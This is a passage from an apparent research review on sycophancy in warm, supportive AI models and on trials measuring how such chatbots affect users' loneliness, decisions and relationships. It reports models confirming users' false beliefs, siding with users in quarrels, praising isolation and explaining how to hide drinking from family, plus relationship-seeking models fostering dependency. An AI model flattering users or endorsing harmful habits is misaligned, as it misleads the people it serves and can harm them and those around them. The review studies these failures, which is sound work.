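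Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was brief, direct and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warmth itself probably caused the errors.

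The kind of warmth they used matters a great deal. They instructed GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings, offer reassurance and say "we". The full instructions are in an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). This style is close to Chi and colleagues' friend persona, which also increased endorsement. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a model to be warm in the way a good therapist is, but they suggest trying it.

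The questions also had clear right answers, unlike a family quarrel. The researchers mention early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, but their main results are about facts.

### A challenge to the warmth result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused much of the decline. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and added a comparison that the original experiment lacked by training models on ChatGPT's unedited replies. These models got worse by about as much as the warm ones, and sometimes by more. On the test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell by 9 points with either kind of training.

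This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversations and barely got worse. Model size may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison on much larger ones, and extra training tends to degrade small models more. Rewriting old ChatGPT replies in a crisp style may also have removed some of their faults.

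Shi and colleagues' challenge is stronger on accuracy than on agreement. They measured sycophancy with opinion questions, and their three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any extra training, which left almost no room for warmth to increase agreement. The finding that warm models agree more with a sad user's false belief therefore still stands, but the size of the general loss of accuracy is in doubt.

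Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task. They wrote firm replies for users who pushed a false view, warm ones for people in distress, and plain or professional ones for most other topics. Training on these replies raised the rate at which Llama resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, while the same training with a warm tone throughout left it at 3.7%. This is progress, but the model still gave in about nine times out of ten. In a single run, they also rewarded a small model directly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but also slightly more sycophantic, less honest and worse at recalling facts.

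### Asking for more and more support

Instead of retraining a model, developers often write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) compared three system prompts on six models. One was empty, and one was a request for a supportive, empathetic and friendly companion. The strongest was an instruction to "help the user feel deeply understood and accepted" and to validate the user's feelings strongly, which is close to the definition of felt support.

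Each model answered 80 invented messages about work stress, eating, loneliness, or alcohol and drugs. In every message, someone described an unhealthy habit and wanted the model to approve of it or help with it. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed reasonably well with the researchers' scores on a sample of 144 replies.

| Average score (0–2) | No prompt | Supportive | Strongly validating |
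|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the user's feelings | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive help | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Recognizes the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Avoids endorsing or aiding harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |

The moderate prompt improved empathy and did little harm elsewhere. The strong prompt added no further empathy and made everything else worse. Its instruction was to validate feelings, but many models also validated the behaviour. One user wanted encouragement to extend a run of days without speaking to anyone, and several replies praised this as "fierce independence". Another user, who was drinking alone in a garage, asked how to hide the bottles from the family, and several models explained how.

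The averages don't show how much the models differed. Safety scores fell sharply for Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, but Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe under the strongest prompt as under none. Claude also kept nearly perfect scores for empathy and constructive help. The messages were designed to elicit approval, and all six models are about a year old, so we can infer little from the scores about everyday use of current models. But two models stayed safe when given the same text as the other four, which is hard to explain if strong comfort and agreement are inseparable.

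### Keeping the judgement fixed while changing the tone

Newer models still drift toward agreement when someone asks them to be more considerate. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, measured this by describing the same conflict to a model twice, once in the user's own voice and once from a neutral outsider's point of view. Their score is

share of cases with less blame in the user's voice + ½ · share with equal blame

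A model that ignores who is speaking scores 0.5, and one that favours the user scores higher. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When instructed to engage more openly with the user's perspective, they scored 0.56 and 0.54. The researchers then had each model write a reply and revise its tone while keeping its original judgement. The replies became much more considerate, and the scores stayed close to their original levels, at 0.48 and 0.50.

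The order probably matters because when a model decides its tone and its verdict together, softening one can soften the other. If it writes the verdict first, it can then adjust only the wording.

Pushing a model away from agreement also has a drawback. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models in conversations of five user messages each, in which a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. They scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the feelings and circumstances the user had described. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy and failed to acknowledge the user properly in 5% of those that tested for acknowledgement. A prompt that put accuracy first cut sycophancy to 7% but raised failures of acknowledgement to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and acknowledgement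 cut sycophancy to 25%, with acknowledgement no worse than under the ordinary prompt.

The combined prompt had similar effects on the three other models that received it. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it probably scored better here than it would elsewhere. A prompt asking only for accuracy still produced less sycophancy than the combined one. But most of the conflict between the two goals disappeared when the instructions mentioned both.

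Chi and colleagues' evidence covers only a model's first reply. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic lapses came after the first reply, usually once the user had pushed back, so a model that at first offers comfort without agreeing can still end up taking the user's side.

### Why agreement tends to come with warmth

One explanation is that comfort and agreement go together in the text models learn from. People who comfort a friend usually take the friend's side and often soften or omit unwelcome truths. A model that learns to sound like a close friend would then pick up these habits too. This fits the warmth experiment well, because GPT-4o had instructions to leave the facts unchanged, yet the trained models still became more willing to confirm false beliefs.

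In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. After learning from example conversations but before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. When the models had only learned to predict text, they agreed with the user on opinion questions about 72% of the time.

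This doesn't rule out a role for users' preferences, since developers often take example conversations from earlier chatbots, and people's approval may have shaped those conversations. One of the three tests also counts validating someone's feelings as sycophancy. Isley and colleagues found that scores on measures of this kind rise when someone rewrites a reply more considerately without changing its verdict, so part of the increase that Yang and colleagues found on that test may be ordinary kindness. A developer who trained a model against such a measure could make it less comforting without reducing its flattery.

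The second explanation is that the methods were crude. Ibrahim and colleagues applied one friendly style to everything from medical questions to computer code, and Lalwani and Salam's strongest prompt didn't mention risk. When researchers were more specific, by naming a therapist's role, fixing the verdict first or asking for honesty and warmth together, much of the extra agreement disappeared. Crude methods therefore seem to explain most of the damage in these experiments. The training text gives models a tendency to agree when they are being warm, and careless methods do not counter it.

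If users demand agreement, better methods won't be enough, because training on their ratings will keep restoring it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, but people do value comfort that comes with an unwelcome verdict. Isley and colleagues had 200 people compare replies that all told someone she was in the wrong. They rated a more considerate version of a human commenter's reply 1.5 points higher than the original on a seven-point scale, and most thought the person would be more likely to listen to it. Model-written replies were already considerate, and improving them raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

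But those 200 people, like Chi and colleagues' raters, were judging someone else's conflict. The verdict was the same in both versions, so they never had to choose between comfort with criticism and comfort with agreement. Isley and colleagues cite an experiment in *Science* in which people preferred replies that blamed the user less. Training on such a preference can make a model more agreeable. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, this happened only when some users wanted validation.

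### A reply to the woman from the birthday lunch

A comforting reply that doesn't take her side could go like this:

> That sounds like a miserable end to the day, and it must be hard to calm down while the messages keep coming. It hurts when your own sister calls you selfish. You can leave her messages until tomorrow if you'd rather. I've only heard your side, so I don't know what was behind it. Do you have any idea what she was hoping for from the lunch?

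The first two sentences are about her feelings. They rely on her account that the messages exist and that her sister used the word "selfish", which is reasonable, but they leave out her claim that her sister always does this. The third sentence takes some pressure off and leaves the choice with her. The last two acknowledge the limits of the model's information and invite her to consider her sister's point of view without guessing what it is.

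A small change would turn the reply into an endorsement. "It hurts to be called selfish when you've done nothing wrong" sides with the user in its last clause, and a rater could miss that. Repeating the comfort in every message would cause a different problem. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) uses the term "over-validation" for a model validating too early, too often or without enough reason, and an hour of it could turn into co-rumination.

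Replying is harder if she writes back, "So you think I am selfish?" More sympathy wouldn't answer her question. The model could say that leaving one lunch early doesn't make anyone selfish, and that it can't tell how the day looked to her sister. That reply is true and would probably comfort her, and it agrees with her only as far as her account supports.

Withholding agreement when she is right would also be a failure. If she pasted in a message in which her sister threatened to turn their mother against her, the model should call it a threat. Pulipaka and colleagues count it as an error when a model refuses to change its view after the user supplies good evidence, but none of the eight models they tested made that error. The models instead had trouble when users asked again without offering new evidence.

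## What happens to people who use supportive models

A model that comforts people without taking their side is worth training only if the comfort helps them. Several teams have randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation with a model, or to no conversation, and measured both what participants thought of the model and how they were doing afterwards.

### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

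The most precise of these trials is the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which 2,028 adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how hard the model tried to befriend people. While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

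new state = old state + λ · v

Here v is the direction, known as a steering vector, and λ is the dose. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ running from −1 to +1. At +1 the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Some people discussed personal and emotional topics with the model, and others discussed British politics.

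On 100-point scales, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. Their sense of being connected and understood, which is close to felt support, was 10 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. But they found the two kinds almost equally helpful, with a 0.2-point difference. The gap in engagingness narrowed over the month because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more engaging.

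Ratings peaked at a dose (λ) of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the emotional displays and claims of lived experience may have put people off. This is mildly reassuring about training on approval, since a developer who followed the ratings would stop short of the most extreme version. But attachment peaked at about the same dose, so the developer would end up near the version people grew most attached to. Commercial models were already becoming more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues found a steady rise across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, with the typical 2025 model equivalent to a dose of 0.28.

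Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a person can crave something that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. On average, this sadness grew over the month, even as people felt less understood. Liking and wanting both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

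Relationship-seeking models made that last pattern more common. One extra person showed it for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also emotional instead of political, one extra person showed it for every 11.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, and people also miss a good colleague who leaves. The measure doesn't cover whether anyone lost sleep or avoided friends to talk to the model. Participants' behaviour did show some sign of attachment, though. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. Overall, the rate of saying goodbye did not clearly differ between relationship-seeking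 and relationship-avoiding versions.

Four weeks of feeling more understood made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into an emotional health score, and those on loneliness and social connection into a social health score. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

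Those intervals are narrow enough to be informative. Suppose that people's scores for feeling understood have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that a 10-point rise is 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.28 between alliance and recovery were entirely causal and carried over to models, emotional health should have improved by

0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

which is well outside the interval. This is the kind of trial-level evidence that medical statisticians want for a surrogate, and here the surrogate moved without the outcome. There are two possible excuses for it. The model raised felt support with jokes and invented experiences, which is not how a good therapist does it, and most participants were well enough to have less to gain than a patient has.

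People who discussed emotional matters with the model for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once. The politics group was slightly better off than this third group, and the emotional group was about the same. Emotional conversations therefore probably did no harm, but may have taken time that people could have spent better. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the month-long and single-conversation experiments, and discussing British politics every weekday seems unlikely to improve mental health.

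### Acting on a model's advice

Conversations with a model might also help people make better decisions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest.

Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The rate was still 62% among people with the most severe problems, and it was no lower when the advice was costly or hard to reverse. But 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed the model's advice, so much of the 76% may reflect how readily people follow suggestions, or say they have.

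The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversation. Right after the session, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined well-being measure than the hobby group, partly because talking about a hobby had briefly made people feel better. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated or already doing better.

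In some of the advice groups, the model knew people's personal details and questionnaire answers. These people followed its advice slightly more often than the other advice groups did (78% against 74%) and had slightly higher well-being at follow-up, but their well-being was no higher than the hobby group's. This is weak evidence that support has to fit the person.

The hobby conversation is a demanding comparison because both groups spent 20 minutes with the same attentive model. If feeling listened to is what helps people, both groups got that help, and a supporter of common factors would predict a tie. The trial's result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that advice on a problem had no lasting benefit over a friendly chat, but not whether the chat itself did any good. A lasting benefit from either conversation is unlikely, since well-being in both groups had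 returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, but ruling one out would require a comparison group that talked to nobody.

A well-being score can also fail to show whether advice was good. Someone who books a medical test or leaves a bad job may have made a sound decision even if they are no happier three weeks later. Luettgau and colleagues measured how people felt and whether they acted, but not whether the action turned out well.

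An experiment with real money suggests that a model can earn a lot of trust without changing what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice. People found the model much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and its advice more convincing (0.91). Yet average donations were £26 after talking to the model, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Each group had roughly 140 people making decisions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

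The model's advice probably changed little because it stayed close to what people already had in mind. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The experiment shows that people can rate an adviser very highly for agreeing with a plan they would have carried out anyway. It doesn't show whether anyone was better off, because the size of a donation isn't a benefit to the giver.

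### Replies that take the user's side

Agreement can change what someone in a quarrel intends to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight turns.

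After the live conversations, people who had talked to the endorsing model felt more in the right by 1.0 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.5 points. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When people wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, about 50% apologized or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

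People still rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This fits the thumbs-up data from Claude, where users approved of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. The result also fills a gap left by the studies in which raters judged strangers' quarrels, because people in the live conversations rated replies about their own quarrels.

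One of the experiments that used imagined scenarios also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-sounding reply had no more effect on people's view of the conflict than a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. This supports the case for separating comfort from agreement, since the endorsement changed people's judgement. But the warm reply didn't get clearly higher quality ratings either, so in this experiment the endorsement also explained people's approval.

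Most of the published criticism concerns a different part of the paper, where Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to be argumentative. When Maier and colleagues gave human advisers and a model similar instructions in their own experiment, the model was still more agreeable. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Meng in *Science*, also raised questions about method and interpretation. In their response to Meng, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a model as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. These objections apply to the comparison between models and people and leave the three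 experiments unaffected, because those compared one kind of reply with another.

The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so endorsement may have made people less willing to apologize, or disapproval may have made them more willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng also worked on, compared an agreeing model with a neutral one in 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had talked to the agreeing model blamed the other person no more than the rest did and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This suggests that much of the earlier effect came from the disapproval. Alternatively, people may hear neutrality as agreement, which Cheng and colleagues had noticed when they tried out neutral replies. In that case, a model that avoids taking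 sides would do little to make someone reconsider.

Nobody checked whether the participants later apologized to anyone. It is also unclear how many of them should have apologized, at least in the live conversations, because the researchers had only one side of each conflict.

### Effects on other relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer, three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest talked to no model. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the trial varied agreement while keeping warmth roughly constant.

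People who talked to the agreeing version felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the model had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they felt almost as understood by the model as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them, and their mood was no worse.

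The researchers think that effortless understanding from a model raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This is plausible and consistent with the statistical analysis, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the effect is small. Because the comparison was with a neutral model, it is also unclear whether agreement lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. People did not begin to withdraw from their friends, which would have been more worrying.

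In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short conversation about a problem of their own with each of the three versions, then picked the one they would like to continue with. About 55% chose the agreeing version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They chose it mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to, rather than because its advice was more useful. This is fairly direct evidence that many people prefer agreement when discussing their own problems and experience it as understanding, although nearly half preferred one of the other versions.

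People can also grow closer to a model that hasn't been deliberately made to agree with them or tailored to them. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had access to their earlier conversations, another's had their answers to a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model each day (*d* = 0.19 per session) and found it more useful (*d* = 0.12), and personalization made no difference to either trend.

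After five days of paid conversations, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people than they were at the start. The exception was the group whose model had their questionnaire answers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using a file of personal data makes a model feel more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is a guess, and the difference it addresses is one of many they tested. No group went without a chatbot, and the stated preference for chatbots may not last. If it does, it would matter to someone whose sister, friends and neighbours know things about the quarrel that no model can know.

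### Loneliness

The best results for felt support come from studies of loneliness, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship. Loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to a person, and more than after watching videos online. The drop recurred over a week of use.

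De Freitas and colleagues also tested why talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness, by comparing an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could do only simple tasks. Feeling heard explained the relief better than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. This is the clearest case in which a model's behaviour raised felt support and people were better off as a result. But the benefit, feeling less lonely, was itself a feeling, and it was measured only minutes after people felt heard. Schoenberger, writing about the study, quotes the marketing professor Hermann praising it as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

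Longer trials have not found that the relief accumulates. Researchers at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a highly supportive AI friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%. The newsletter selfctrl adds that the chatbot reduced students' negative moods compared with the journal. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion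 had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. It was also less habit-forming than the word games, which should ease some of the concern about addiction.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known that they get from another person. This is probably not the full explanation, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' research felt almost as understood by an agreeing model as by people they knew. A simpler explanation is that a student who texts a fellow student gains an acquaintance as well as a pleasant exchange. The two may see each other in class and become friends.

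In a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly. The trial can't show whether chatbots reduce loneliness because every group used one, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

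The more useful comparison is between people who typed to the chatbot, people who used a voice with a professional manner, and people who used a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Those who used either voice ended up very slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Dependence was lowest with the engaging voice, where critics might have expected more of it. However, the analysis controlled for the time people spent, and people used the engaging voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for typing). The analysis would therefore not show any harm an engaging model does by keeping people talking.

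People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others and were more dependent on it. This is weak evidence that the chatbot caused these outcomes, because people chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people.

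Taking the model away avoids this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the websites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Two weeks after regaining access, they were still less lonely (by 0.16), although nearly a third of participants didn't answer that survey. Their mood and general well-being hadn't changed.

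This is weak evidence against supportive models, because only about 3% of the participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A model can evidently replace some human contact just by being useful, and making it colder wouldn't restore that contact.

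### Felt support and outcomes side by side

The table compares how people felt about a model with what happened to them. Some trials did not measure felt support, so a few entries give trust or mood instead.

| Study | Comparison | How people felt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model, 4 weeks | 10 points more understood (of 100) | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
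| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat, 20 minutes | Advice seemed equally helpful | No difference in well-being after 2–3 weeks |
| Maier and colleagues | AI or human adviser, one chat | Much more trust in the AI | No detectable difference in donations |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or disapproving model, one chat | More trust, higher ratings | Less willing to repair a conflict |
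| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeing or neutral model, 3 weeks | More understood | Slightly less satisfied with social life; same mood |
| Akbulut and colleagues | First day or last day, 5 days | Closer to the model | Less comfortable asking people for advice in two of three groups |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Empathetic companion or plain assistant | More heard | Less lonely straight afterwards |
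| UBC News | Supportive chatbot or journal, 2 weeks | Fewer negative moods | No difference in loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | Engaging voice or text, 4 weeks | Not compared here | Slightly less lonely and dependent, for equal time spent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Not compared here | Less lonely without AI |

When people felt more supported, the only clear improvement came within minutes. Over two to four weeks, there was usually no detectable difference. Worse outcomes came mainly from models that agreed with people, which is consistent with the earlier worked example if agreement raises felt support and harms users.

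### Harm or merely no benefit

A supportive model harms a user if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Many of these trials can't show that, because they compared one model with another. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people who used a supportive model were less willing to apologize than people whose model had criticized them, but they may not have been less willing than they would have been without a chatbot. In trials with a comparison group that kept a journal, played word games or had no advice, people who used the supportive chatbot usually did neither better nor worse than that group on the main outcome.

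A model that does nothing for people can still leave them worse off if it replaces something better. The students who chatted with an AI friend did no worse than those who kept a journal, but they missed the relief that a fellow student would have given them. How much this matters depends on what the user would otherwise have done. For the woman from the birthday lunch, an evening with a chatbot is a poor substitute for calling a good friend, but perhaps better than lying awake rereading her sister's messages.

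Averages can also hide people who get much worse. Luettgau and colleagues found that depression or anxiety worsened noticeably in about 6% to 8% of people, whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. That is reassuring about common harms, but no trial of this size can rule out rare ones. If none of *n* people suffers a particular serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,302 people, that is about one in 770, or 1,300 in every million users. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, which an ordinary chatbot might not do.

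In none of these experiments did people talk to a supportive model for more than about four weeks. Longer experiments might have found harm, since attachment was still growing when Kirk and colleagues stopped, or benefit, since a repaired friendship or a better job takes more than a month to make a difference. The trends can't be extended with any confidence, because the novelty of the relationship-seeking models was wearing off as attachment grew, and people might have stopped using them.

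Most participants were ordinary members of the public who were paid to talk at set times, often about set topics. If a study finds no benefit or no harm in healthy volunteers, that result may not hold for someone in distress who has nobody else to call. Therabot did reduce symptoms in people who had them, though it offered techniques as well as warmth.

The age of the models only partly limits these findings. Several of these trials used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a model from 2024. Current models may give better advice, so Luettgau and colleagues' result could be out of date. But Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues controlled the behaviour they studied, and people's reactions to agreement or to a show of friendship are unlikely to change with each new release. The amount a model agrees by default does change, and recent models seem to agree less with users when judging a quarrel.

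The largest gap is in the kinds of support tested over several weeks. Kirk and colleagues raised felt support with a show of friendship, and Ibrahim and colleagues with agreement. Neither team tested what a good therapist does, which is to ask questions and acknowledge the feeling without giving a verdict. The evidence against the idea that felt support benefits people is therefore strongest for the easiest ways to raise it, which training on approval is also most likely to produce.

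## Other targets and who decides what counts as benefit

The trials just described judged conversations mainly by how people were doing days or weeks later. A defender of felt support can reject that standard. A widow who talks to a chatbot can't get her husband back, but if she feels less alone for an hour, that may be the benefit itself rather than a poor proxy for something else. The defender can also object that if she says the conversation helped and a company overrules her on the basis of its questionnaires, the company seems to be putting its idea of a good life in place of hers.

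### A pleasant conversation that changed nothing

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. Supporters of the three would disagree about how much a person benefits from a conversation that felt good and changed nothing else.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant, so they count the widow's hour of comfort in full. But they give her later experiences equal weight. If the comfort leads to a week of brooding, it leaves her worse off overall. If it replaces a phone call that would have cheered her up for longer, it leaves her worse off than the call would have.

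In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as having close friends, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want friends and not just the feeling of having them. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot cares about her is, to a mild degree, like a person in the tank.

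Desire theorists think people are better off when they get what they want. A sympathetic conversation gave the woman from the birthday lunch what she wanted if she only wanted to vent, but not if she wanted her sister back, however good it felt. Many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts, which rules out some of what people ask for in anger. Their view is harder to apply when a model changes what the user wants. If a user arrives hoping to reconcile with her sister and leaves wanting a clean break, never speaking to her sister again would satisfy her new desire but not her original one.

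Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most lists include pleasure, so comfort still counts as a benefit. But if the model persuaded the woman of something false about her sister, she is worse off on this view, even if she never finds out and feels fine. Anderson and colleagues cite a related tradition that goes back to Aristotle, in which well-being means flourishing through virtuous action, but they don't commit to any one theory.

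All three groups could count the widow's comfort as a benefit, provided it doesn't leave her worse off in some other way. They would disagree about loneliness, because a lonely person usually wants company and not just relief from the feeling. They would disagree most about endorsement that leaves a user contented and mistaken. The defence of felt support is therefore sound for some conversations, but a developer can't identify which ones from a high rating.

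### Whether it is paternalistic to look past a rating

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Blocking the woman from using an agreeable chatbot would be paternalistic. Declining to train on her thumbs-up is less clearly so, since it doesn't stop her from doing anything and the developer has to train the model toward some target. It may still be paternalistic, though, because a developer who decides that people need more challenge imposes that opinion on millions of users who never asked for it.

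Users also change their minds. The woman may give a reply top marks tonight and regret acting on it in a month. A developer who gives more weight to her later opinion is still relying on her judgement. The later opinion isn't always better, though, because someone who has recovered may forget how badly she needed comforting.

Sharma and colleagues use the idea of disempowerment to try to define harm without deciding what a good life is. They judge a user's beliefs by the facts, but her value judgements and actions only by her own values. They follow the psychotherapist Carl Rogers in treating values as something each person has to discover, and they warn that an AI that substitutes its own values risks disempowering people even if its intentions are good. They don't count taking advice or losing a skill as harm in itself. They also accept that users may approve of disempowering conversations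 because those users really want to defer to the AI.

This seems a reasonable way to divide authority. The woman decides how much her sister matters to her, but wanting her sister to be cruel doesn't make her cruel. This division still leaves out the sister, who never rates the conversation and may lose a lot because of it. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add limits on harm to other people, whatever the user prefers.

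### Asking again later

The simplest alternative is to ask users the same question after a few days or weeks. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups that developers would use first to evaluate models and then, if the answers proved valid, to train them. The questions could cover regret, clarity and progress toward the user's goals.

Follow-ups are impractical for judging single replies but quite practical for comparing two versions of a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly

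n ≈ 15.7 / d²

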